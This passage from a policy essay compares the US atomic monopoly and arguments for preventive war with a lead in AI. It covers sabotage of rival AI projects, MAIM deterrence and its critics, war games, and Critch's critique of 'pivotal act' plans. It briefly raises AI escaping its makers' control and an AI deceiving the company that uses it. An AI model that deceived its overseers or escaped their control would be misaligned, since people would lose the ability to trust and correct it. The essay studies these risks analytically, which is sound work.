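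Stalin also decided he must not look frightened. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, the Americans hoped the bomb would make the Soviet side more willing to compromise. Battle repeats a report that Secretary of State James Byrnes told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Molotov took a hard line anyway. Stalin called this policy "tenacity and steadfastness" and feared that any concession would invite more pressure. According to Holloway, the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but less willing to compromise.

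This makes it less likely that Russell's ultimatum would have worked, since it depended on Stalin giving in. The evidence is indirect, because Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with atomic attack. The closest he came was in July 1948, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. An open threat of war might have frightened Stalin into accepting inspections, but it would have had to overcome his belief that yielding to threats was itself dangerous.

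### Why NSC 68 rejected preventive war

The fullest official answer to the advocates is in the National Security Council's *NSC 68* of April 1950, which considers four policies: carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and building up Western strength much faster. *NSC 68* rejects going to war but agrees with the advocates on nearly everything else, including that the Soviet Union wanted to dominate the world, that American military power was declining relative to Soviet power, and that the situation might become disastrous by 1954.

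NSC 68 took the case for war seriously. Supporters of war claimed that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West and held back its army only because that suited it. Some added that democracies could not mobilize properly without the shock of war. NSC 68 called this argument powerful in the light of history, but insisted that the West would have to prove it wrong.

NSC 68's military objection to war was in line with the Harmon committee's findings. The case for war assumed that the United States could attack strongly enough to give the West a decisive advantage, but it could attack only with atomic weapons. NSC 68 did not expect these to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop it from dominating most or all of Europe and Asia. It predicted a long war that would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe.

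The drafters also had objections that did not depend on the number of bombs. They thought most Americans would probably support the war once it began, but that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just or that their government had honestly tried everything else. The drafters expected these doubts to be stronger abroad, especially in Western Europe after a Soviet occupation. The doubts would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order after the war. Victory would also bring the United States little closer to winning the argument over communism, which the drafters considered the fundamental conflict.

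NSC 68 concluded that these considerations ruled out an attack unless it was demonstrably a counter-attack against a blow "on its way or about to be delivered". In that case it wanted the United States to strike with its full weight, if possible before the Soviet blow landed. This is preemption in the strict sense, much narrower than General Anderson's doctrine, which treated the building of a hostile force as an act of war. NSC 68 also noted that the United States was not prepared to use its atomic superiority as a threat to extract agreements, which ruled out Russell's policy as well.

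Simple models of preventive war leave out the fourth policy, a rapid military build-up. They fix the rival's rise in advance, so the leader can only fight or decline. NSC 68 pointed out that the United States was devoting only about 6% of its national output to military spending and could afford several times as much. The proposal looked politically unrealistic in 1950 until the Korean War began a few months later. The defence budget roughly tripled by 1953, and the American arsenal grew from 299 bombs in 1950 to 1,703 in 1954. The date at which NSC 68 had predicted disaster passed without one.

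### What can be said for the advocates

The military evidence against preventive war is strong for the years when the arsenal was tiny, but the idea was less foolish than it may look now. Writing in 1959, Brodie thought that a serious person could still discuss it until about 1950, when the Soviet Union began to build a substantial stockpile. Gentile adds that later writers, including Truman in his memoirs, described 1945 to 1950 in terms of deterrence, although military planners at the time were thinking about how to win a war. For officers trained to think that way, attacking first was a fairly natural extension of existing doctrine.

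The historian Marc Trachtenberg went further in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), a study of the years 1949 to 1954. He found that concern about the shifting nuclear balance extended well beyond a few outspoken generals and influenced American policy. On his account, the government behaved cautiously while it felt weak in 1950 and 1951, and became more willing to risk a wider war as its rearmament took effect. In September 1953, President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum to his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. The Air & Space Forces Association thinks Eisenhower never seriously considered the preventive option that planners put to him that year. Brodie's small minority and Trachtenberg's wider concern are compatible, because many people who feared losing the nuclear advantage did not want to attack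 while it lasted.

The advocates were also right that a later war would be far worse. The combined yield of the American arsenal grew from 4.19 megatons in 1949 to 20,491 megatons in 1960, a nearly 5,000-fold increase. Waiting turned out well because the later war never came, which may have been partly luck. Russell put the chance of war at about 60% in the early 1950s. The peace that followed does not prove him wrong, because his estimate still left about a 40% chance of peace.

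The decades of peace that followed do count against him to some degree. Suppose somebody in 1950 had been equally unsure whether the chance of war was 60% or 10%. Peace had a 40% chance under the first estimate and a 90% chance under the second, so after decades of peace that person should think the 10% estimate more likely, by about 69% to 31%. Even such a large event should change their opinion only moderately. The better argument for restraint uses only what officials could have known at the time. They had good reason to expect that an early war would be long, that they would lose Western Europe at least for a while, and that the Soviet Union might still build a bomb afterwards.

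### How far the comparison with AI goes

A leader in AI would face some of the same problems. It might be the only one with a new capability when it had done the least to make that capability usable, as in 1947, when the United States had 13 bombs and 22 suitable aircraft. It would have to guess how close its rivals were, and American guesses about the Soviet Union were badly wrong before and after 1949. A public display of its superiority might also persuade a half-hearted rival to start a crash programme.

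An AI lead differs from the atomic monopoly in at least four important ways. First, an AI leader would probably know less about its rival than a well-informed government knew about Soviet bombs. Atomic bombs can be counted, at least in principle, and each needs a certain amount of plutonium, so Holloway can give the days on which the Soviet Union had enough for its second and third bombs. Investigators can count AI chips too, but the number of chips is only a rough guide to what a project can do with them, and an unreleased model may be better than anything the public has seen.

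Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build reactors and produce the material. Someone who stole an advanced AI model could run it as soon as they had enough chips. This makes the leader's advantage more fragile. It also makes a rival harder to disarm, because a laboratory can keep copies of its work in several places. Destroying its chips would be closer to bombing a reactor. But the leader could use its own software at once, without waiting three years for aircraft, so an early attack might be more practical in AI than it was in 1947.

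In the 1940s the US government controlled the whole American atomic programme, and civilians kept the bombs away from the generals who most wanted to use them. Today private companies build the leading American AI systems. A company's directors could order a cyberattack on a foreign project without asking the president, even if the attack risked a conflict with a nuclear-armed state.

The largest difference is that AI may be dangerous even if nobody decides to use it as a weapon. A Soviet bomb threatened American cities only if Stalin or his successors ordered its use, and fear of retaliation gave them a reason not to. That fear would not restrain an AI that its makers could not control. If a rival is months away from building such a system, there is much less reason to wait than there was in 1950, and the argument for acting early is in that respect stronger than Kenney's or Russell's.

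But an AI rival who understood the danger would also want to stop, whereas Stalin gained something from having the bomb. Governments took about ten years after Hiroshima to reach a comparable understanding of nuclear war. Holloway dates it to the mid-1950s, after hydrogen bomb tests had shocked the leaders on both sides and they had seen at the 1955 Geneva summit that the other side was afraid too. An AI leader with a lead of a few months would be hoping for the same change of mind in a small fraction of that time.

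## How rivals respond to an attack that does not finish them

If an AI leader attacks its rivals without a decisive advantage, it will probably damage their projects but not end them. The rivals' response will depend on what they still have and what they now believe about the attacker. The closest historical cases are air strikes on nuclear programmes. In the best-studied one, the country that was attacked lost time but resumed its programme with more determination.

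### Why a partial success provokes a response

Suppose the laboratory with a four-month lead corrupts the training runs of every rival it can reach and ruins many of their chips. The rivals' researchers still know how they built their models, and some of them have copies on disconnected drives. The rivals may also have data centres that the leader didn't know about. Anyone can download Moonshot's open-weight Kimi models, so if an attacker destroyed every copy the company held, Moonshot could get them back from somebody else. If a rival belongs to a nuclear-armed state, the attack leaves that state's nuclear forces intact.

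The attack also shows the rivals that the leader is willing to use its lead against them, which they could only guess at before. They will expect a second attack as soon as the leader finds what it missed, and this gives them a reason to hit back quickly.

Rivals also have less to lose after an attack. A rival may hold back to protect its data centres, but it has little reason to do so once the leader has wrecked them. If both sides lose their best data centres, the leader loses more. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND point out that a state losing the race might gladly accept an exchange of losses. Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen.

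A rival can respond without using AI. It may have weaker AI but plenty of missiles, or control materials that the leader's industry needs. If it has nuclear weapons, it can also raise the risk of nuclear war. Fearon, in the same volume, mentions Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into Russia. Ukraine was weaker by most measures, but it still reached aircraft that Russia had presumably thought were safe.

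### Retaliation, acceleration and coalitions

Retaliation means hurting the attacker, either to stop it from attacking again or in revenge. The victim must know who attacked it to retaliate. Mueller notes that nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a state might hide a cyberattack or sabotage. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. This is a serious problem for a leader that wants to stop every rival at once, because its attack has to be large. If every other advanced project failed in the same week, the leader would be the obvious suspect.

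A victim that is unsure who attacked it might blame the wrong country. Rendall and colleagues add that after a hidden cyberattack, a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised, so both sides might expect to win. Fearon sees a possible benefit in the same uncertainty, because a government that can't tell whether its networks are secure will have less confidence in any complicated military operation and might be more reluctant to start one. This is less reassuring after an attack, when a nuclear state might fear for its command networks and give computers more control over launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

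Acceleration means that the victim rebuilds its programme with more money, people and urgency. It can do this without knowing who attacked it. Suppose a rival needs T more months to reach some dangerous capability, and the attack destroys D months of its work. If it then works g times as fast as before, it arrives after

time to arrival = (T + D) / g

The attack delays the rival only if D is greater than (g − 1) × T, where D is the setback in months at the rival's original pace, T is the number of months it had left before the attack, and g is its new speed as a multiple of the old one. Suppose the attack sets the rival back six months and the rival responds by working 30% faster. If it was 12 months from its goal, it now needs 13.8 months, a delay of less than two months. A rival that was 24 months away would now need 23.1 months and would finish about a month sooner than it would have without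 the attack.

By this reasoning, an attack is less likely to backfire when the rival is close to its goal, because speeding up then saves the rival little time. This favours a leader with a small lead, but the delay from the attack is still short. The risk of backfiring also depends on how much the rival can speed up. A company that already spends every dollar it can raise may not be able to go faster, especially with fewer chips. A government that had treated AI as one priority among many could greatly increase its effort, as Stalin did with his atomic project after Hiroshima.

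A coalition against the leader can include countries it did not attack, even its allies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect even a state's allies to be gravely concerned if it lets AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight, because a loss of control would threaten them too. An ally that also learned of an attack on every other project would wonder whether its own project was safe. Coalition members could respond without fighting by lending the victim computing power, giving it copies of their models, or no longer supplying the leader. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so even an American leader depends on factories abroad.

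A coalition takes longer to organize than a cyberattack, and governments that depend on the leader might not join. But a leader whose advantage lasts only a few months needs the other countries to stay divided until it has secured a more lasting one.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back at Israel at the time, but it accelerated its nuclear efforts. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources that became available after 2003 and found that the attack had mixed effects. Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without having firmly decided to build one. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme, which was inefficient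 but had brought Iraq close to a nuclear capability ten years later.

Others argue that the attack worked because it delayed Iraq's weapons programme. Iraq lost its reactor and had to try enriching uranium, which was slower and harder. It still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the war and inspections that followed ended the programme. Critics reply that Osirak was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, since international inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it.

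Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is compatible with much of the case that the attack delayed Iraq's nuclear program, because Iraq could try harder on a slower route. But the attack did not end the program. That took a much larger war, which Iraq brought on by invading Kuwait. An AI leader could hardly plan on its rival provoking a similar war.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking if they had recently fought the other country, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. These findings concern when states attack and provide little evidence about whether attacking works.

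Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded in *Attacking the Atom* (2011) that attacks on nuclear facilities had delayed some programmes, but that the most successful attacks took place in circumstances unlikely to recur. There are few cases, and several of the attacks were part of larger wars, so it is hard to separate the effect of bombing a reactor from the effect of everything else. The record supports the claim that strikes can delay a programme, but it isn't enough to estimate how long the delay would last.

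Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran retaliated with missiles against Israel and an American air base in Qatar. The Pentagon's intelligence agency first estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by a few months. In July the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years, while the director of the CIA said some facilities would take years to rebuild. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

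The disagreement over the delay matters as much as the delay itself. The United States had some of the best intelligence in the world and had chosen the targets, but its agencies could not quickly agree on what the bombs had achieved. After the attack, outsiders also knew less about what remained. The leader in an AI race would have even more trouble judging what its attack had achieved, because a surviving model is much easier to hide than a stock of uranium.

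In all these cases the attacker was far stronger than its target. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and Iraq had none. In 2025 Israeli and American aircraft flew over Iran with little resistance. An American AI leader three or four months ahead of China would be attacking a country with its own nuclear arsenal, a very large industrial base and AI almost as good as the attacker's. If much stronger states gained only a delay, a leader with a small lead should probably expect to gain less.

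### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals might sabotage a leader's bid for dominance before they are attacked, by means ranging from secretly degrading a training run to physically damaging data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call their theory of deterrence by such sabotage *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

The argument starts from the danger that a much more powerful AI would pose to everyone who doesn't have it. Its owner could use it to dominate them, or could lose control of it, in which case the AI itself may threaten their survival. Other states have a strong reason to intervene in both cases, so they don't need to know which one they face.

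Rivals may also have the means to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company in a race would rather spend getting ahead.

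Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the threat works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, because the prospect of losing the project is itself the deterrent.

They most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. They think this is the most plausible way for one state to pull far ahead, and also a plausible way to lose control of the AI systems.

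A reader defending MAIM in an online discussion argued that a state's security depends on the gap between its AI and its rival's. If both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other. By this reasoning, a leader a few months ahead is fairly safe while it only develops and sells AI, but becomes a target once it starts preparing to make its lead permanent.

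A leader preparing a decisive act would probably withhold its best system from customers, move a lot of computing power to one project and explore other people's networks. Close rivals might notice some of this. They would also have a good idea of what the leader's system could do, since they would be about to build something similar. If they concluded that an attack was coming, they would have a reason to strike during the preparations, which would be preemption in the strict sense.

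If AI projects are easy to sabotage, the leader's attack is more likely to succeed, but its rivals can sabotage the leader's project too. If they are hard to sabotage, the leader is safer, but its attack will probably fail. A large lead might let it escape this dilemma by being good at both attack and defence, but a three-month lead probably won't.

### Objections to MAIM and the replies

Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI development with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable and visible in time to respond. AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A state might hide a data centre underground or spread a training run over many sites, and even an open project may reveal little about how dangerous its system is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an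 Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same objection, that MAIM requires states to see each other's progress and that this is harder than the theory assumes.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected this uncertainty to be dangerous in itself. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help would be a clear enough line. They say most projections have this process taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to react. They add that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to test the exact threshold.

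The comparison with critical infrastructure is only partly convincing. Everybody notices a blackout, but a laboratory can hand research over to AI gradually, until people are approving decisions they no longer really make. There may be no particular week when the handover happens. A slow takeoff therefore gives rivals more time to react but makes it harder for them to tell when to do so.

Another objection is that sabotage might not do enough damage. Wildeford and Delaney note that states can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the largest data centres are few and exposed, and that sabotage only has to delay a project for some years,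 until states can agree on inspections. If the delay after each attack is as short as calculated above, delaying a project that long would take repeated attacks, and each would risk war.

Even sabotage that works might fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observed that a state that gives up its project in response to a threat loses about as much as a state that keeps going and is sabotaged. It might as well keep going. The point is easier to assess with a simple condition. Let V be the value of winning the race, S the value of the slower programme a state can keep if it holds back, and s the chance that its rivals' sabotage succeeds. If a sabotaged project is worth nothing, the state keeps racing when

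(1 − s) × V > S

If holding back means giving up everything, a rival should take any chance of getting past the sabotage. But if a slower programme is worth 40% as much to the rival as winning, sabotage that succeeds more than 60% of the time is enough to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja in effect reply by making S larger. They want states to threaten sabotage only against especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so that a state can avoid those methods and still develop useful AI. They add that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. This seems a good answer to the objection as stated, but only if the threatened state believes it will be left alone if it holds back.

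Escalation is probably the most serious difficulty. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If so, their threat of sabotage isn't credible. The United States could also reject MAIM by threatening massive retaliation, protecting its projects and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky but not obviously riskier than a MAIM arrangement without agreed limits.

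Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race. In their view, a state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and sabotaging its project is self-defence. They expect opinion to shift towards this view as governments understand the stakes. They want states to agree on a series of increasingly severe measures, talk regularly about which activities they would not tolerate, and eventually inspect each other's data centres. Without these steps, they warn, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the best models.

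Their argument that the dangers exist anyway is fair, but it doesn't show that announcing a policy of sabotage reduces them. A government is unlikely to accept that it was the aggressor after a rival destroys its data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, take an intermediate position. They count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, especially if a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They also think carefully designed deterrence might be an alternative to racing, though they trust cooperation more.

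Mazarr also disagrees with MAIM more broadly. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that nobody gains total control at any single moment. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be so complicated that gains there don't keep pace with increases in intelligence. He reads most reports on Chinese opinion as showing that experts there see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

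If Mazarr is right, both the leader and its rivals have less reason to launch a preventive attack. But he acknowledges that beliefs matter as much as the facts, and that those beliefs could change if a clear threshold appeared. If the leader attempted a decisive act, they would change at once, because rivals would see that at least one well-informed party thought total control was possible.

### How to avert an attack

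Mueller sorts ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into three approaches, which he calls "protect and preempt," "threaten and respond," and "reassure and reward." His chapter is about deterring attacks between the United States and China, but he says most of it also applies to attacks between companies.

*Protect and preempt* makes an attack less likely to succeed. Besides the measures that Burdette and Demelash suggest, a state can intercept attacks, hide its facilities and put some of its spare capacity in allied countries. It has to pay for most of this in advance. An attacker can target chips, power supplies, software or people, so a state that protects all but one of these may have gained little. Protection is also a poor deterrent against attacks that cost almost nothing, such as some cyberattacks, because the attacker may as well try. The approach also includes attacking the other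 side's weapons first, which Mueller warns could start a major war.

*Threaten and respond* deters an attack by threatening retaliation that would outweigh the attacker's gains. Since the attacker would probably use hackers, agents or missiles rather than an army, the victim would have to threaten the attacking country itself, and with more than equal damage to its AI industry. Nuclear weapons may deter a large bombing campaign against data centres, but they are much less useful against limited or deniable sabotage, because nobody believes that a government would start a nuclear war over it. If a government announces exactly what it will punish, its opponent learns how far it can safely go.

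The *reassure and reward* strategy makes peace more attractive than attacking. Japan went to war in 1941 partly because its leaders thought the alternative was worse, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they faced a decisive defeat in AI. Developing AI jointly, being open about progress and sharing the benefits could all help. But reputations change slowly, and rivals judge a state more by its actions than its promises.

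These approaches can work against each other. A state can't protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals. Sharing technology may make a rival less hostile but more capable of attacking. Mueller therefore favours measures that help with one approach without harming the others, such as building spare capacity and getting better at identifying attackers. He also advises the leader not to exaggerate the military value of AGI when its rival is already nervous, although he admits that companies seeking investors have strong incentives to exaggerate it.

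The main practical disagreement between RAND's researchers and the defenders of MAIM is whether states should protect themselves or remain exposed to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation because, they argue, mutual vulnerability restrains each side. Mazarr argues that this gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his view, nuclear peace lasted because neither side could disarm the other, and constant threats to strike first would have undermined it. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines promises not to attack the other side's AI, better intelligence about its progress, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and a large effort to protect society as a whole.

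Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also start from the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI as these appear. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

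Whether resilience makes the world safer depends on which danger is greater. If governments are most likely to fight because they misjudge each other, resilience helps, since a country that can survive an attack has less reason to panic. If a project is about to escape human control, resilience makes it harder for outsiders to stop it. Resilience looks more useful when the leader's lead is small, because rivals then only have to survive a few months to catch up. However, a leader that saw its rivals becoming more resilient might act before they had finished.

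### Evidence from war games

Nobody has fought over AI in this way, so some researchers have run role-playing exercises instead. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the American president in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted government support.

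Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage argued for a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether an advantage would last.

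This is useful evidence about how a leader might talk itself into acting, but weaker evidence about how the victim would respond, since the participants advised only one side. Still, it suggests that officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same intelligence, depending on what they already believed about AGI.

In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, teams play large technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying AI that would transform the world. The game's developers have become more concerned about this over time.

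The players know that nobody will really die, and the game is partly meant to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, so it may produce more wars than reality would. Its results are better evidence of which responses people think of than of how often they would choose them. In the games, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it and made relations between the players less stable.

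## What an attempt does to trust and legitimacy

A leader that attacks its rivals without defeating them still has to deal with them afterward. It will want their chips, their customers and perhaps their signatures on an agreement, and it will want the same from countries that only watched. Whether it gets them depends partly on trust, which is what others expect it to do next, and partly on legitimacy, which is whether they accept its right to act. A leader a few months ahead needs both because it can't impose its will on people who fear and resent it, as an actor with a decisive advantage could.

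Trust and legitimacy don't always go together. Many governments accept that the UN Security Council may authorize force, although they distrust several of its permanent members. A rival might be sure that a company will never attack again, because the company has used up its only method, and still deny that it had any right to attack the first time. A failed attack would damage both trust and legitimacy. The leader would have to give others evidence about its future conduct to regain their trust, but it would need their consent to regain legitimacy.

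### Harm done by the plan itself

Some of the damage may come before any attack, as Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the essay that led to his proposal of pivotal processes. He considers an institution that plans to shut down all other advanced AI projects by force, which for him includes anything that violates or threatens private property or the norms of public communication. The institution might hack its competitors, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flood the media with machine-written campaigns against them, or demonstrate a frightening capability and threaten them if they don't stop.

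An institution planning preemptive action has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expects this attitude to make other institutions unwilling to work with it. He also expects distrust within the team as it grows, because some new members won't share the founders' outlook and ordinary disagreements will start to look like signs that somebody will betray the plan. If the team ever gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or protect themselves.

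Competitors would probably learn that the institution was willing to break into their property, because staff change jobs and talk. Some might also fear for their safety, since an attack on hardware can injure people nearby. Critch thinks this would make competitors more desperate to develop advanced AI first and more willing to take risks. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he adds that somebody hired for a willingness to invade other people's property might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

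Critch based these claims on reasoning and measured none of them. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured such an attack, but none of the successful laboratories he spoke to agreed with them, so he had no example to observe. OpenAI's early history gives some support to the link between fear and racing. In 2017 one of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk that OpenAI's goal included avoiding an AI dictatorship, which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create. That fear helped to motivate a competitor even though DeepMind had announced no plan to attack anybody. The prediction about suspicion inside the team has less support. The Manhattan Project was huge, secret and directed against an enemy, and its staff cooperated well enough to build the bomb, although a few of them passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

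One reader replied that making the subject taboo is also dangerous, because a laboratory that has never discussed a pivotal act will have to improvise at the last minute if one turns out to be necessary. This is a fair point about public discussion, but outsiders can study the question without any laboratory adopting the plan. A small lead makes Critch's case stronger. The plan harms the laboratory for as long as the laboratory holds it, but helps only if the attack succeeds, which is unlikely with a lead of months.

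### Why others would doubt a promise of restraint

A leader that frightens its rivals could promise not to attack them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable if it were about to gain a decisive advantage. They call the two obstacles mentioned earlier the *power shift* problem, that the leader will be far less constrained, and the *type shift* problem, that its intentions may change. In signalling theory, a state's type is what it really wants, which other states cannot observe. The standard models assume that a state's type stays the same.

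Talk is cheap, so a leader that wants others to believe it usually has to accept some cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would embarrass it | A dominant state may not care about embarrassment |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI obey its rules | An aggressive leader would pay too |
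| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of those safeguards | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, with the money back if it keeps the promise | Assets that a third party holds | The assets have to be worth more than domination |

An aggressive leader would pay a sunk cost because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war. It could pay, wait until it was strong enough, and then attack. In Patell and Guest's model of tied hands, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only if

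penalty for breaking the promise ≥ gain from dominating the rival

Almost no penalty is large enough to deter a leader from breaking its word if doing so would give it control of the world. A leader that will never have a decisive advantage has less to gain from breaking its word, and other countries will still be strong enough to punish it. Its promise is therefore easier to believe, provided it hasn't already attacked anyone.

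The most practical reducible cost Patell and Guest suggest is for the United States to place a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked an adversary, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To avoid that loss, the United States would have to strike the host and the adversary at the same time. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and Patell and Guest admit that the idea is far from anything Washington would consider today.

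A leader could also try to make it impossible for itself to attack, an approach called a *foreclosure guarantee*, though such guarantees seem a long way off. The leader might build AI that refuses to help with conquest, or weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked. An adversary would then have to be sure that these systems worked as described, that nobody could trick their sensors, and that the leader had no others hidden. It would also have to be sure that the AI would not help to build a successor without the same limits. An AI that is good at research might invent a new weapon even if it would never fire one.

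Ordinary law helps less, but a leader's promise is more believable if its officials need someone else's permission to attack. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress a larger role in decisions about first strikes, but the wording would matter. A 2014 American bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An AI-run cyberattack on every rival data centre might involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon. Presidents can also order covert action, and exceptions in the law let them withhold the details from most of Congress for long periods. Closing these gaps would reassure rivals a little, although new rules about AI weapons might also convince them that such weapons were nearly ready.

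### Why uncertainty helps the leader

Reassurance becomes easier if adversaries are unsure how strong the leader will be. They may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. In a simplified version of Patell and Guest's model, an adversary attacks when

chance of being dominated × harm of being dominated > cost of war

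Suppose domination would be five times as bad for the adversary as a war. It will then attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 20%. If it is certain that the United States will have a decisive advantage, the United States has to convince it that the chance of the advantage being used is below 20%. The United States needs to provide far less reassurance if the adversary thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States will get one if it is. The chance that the United States will have the advantage is then 30%, so the adversary will stay at peace as long as it thinks the United States is less than two-thirds likely to use it.

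Patell and Guest add that the promise may not have to last forever, because adversaries who expect to catch up need to believe in the leader's restraint only until they do. For a rival three months behind, that could be only months, so officials would have less time to leave or change their minds.

An attempted attack would destroy most of this. In the example, once the rival was almost sure that the leader would use a decisive advantage, it would put the chance of being dominated at nearly 30%, which is enough to make it attack. The failure might persuade the rival that the leader was weaker than it had feared, but this would do little to reassure a rival that expects AI to keep improving, because the next attempt would use a better system. New promises from the leader would also be hard to believe, since it would already have shown that the existing penalties were too small to stop it.

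### A company's right to act

Even a leader that everyone trusted might have no right to shut down other people's AI. Critch agrees that humanity should have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was developing one unsafely, but he disagrees that AI companies should be the ones planning to build them. A company would have to trust its own AI with the attack, and that AI might be deceiving it. The company would also have a conflict of interest, because the projects it judged too dangerous to continue would belong to its competitors.

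Critch's essay originally referred to "legitimate" regulation. A reader objected that people use the word to dismiss whatever established institutions dislike, without giving a reason. Critch agreed and changed the phrase to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors". The new wording is more useful because readers can determine who agreed to the action beforehand.

A state has a better claim to legitimacy than a company, though often not a very good one. Its own law lets it use force at home. Abroad, the UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and a preventive strike on a foreign data centre would probably fit neither. Still, a state has courts and usually some way of replacing its leaders, and its victims can negotiate with it afterwards. American law makes it a crime for a company to break into a competitor's computers,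 even in retaliation. Truman's administration disavowed Matthews and removed Anderson within days of their remarks, but nobody outside a company can dismiss its directors that quickly.

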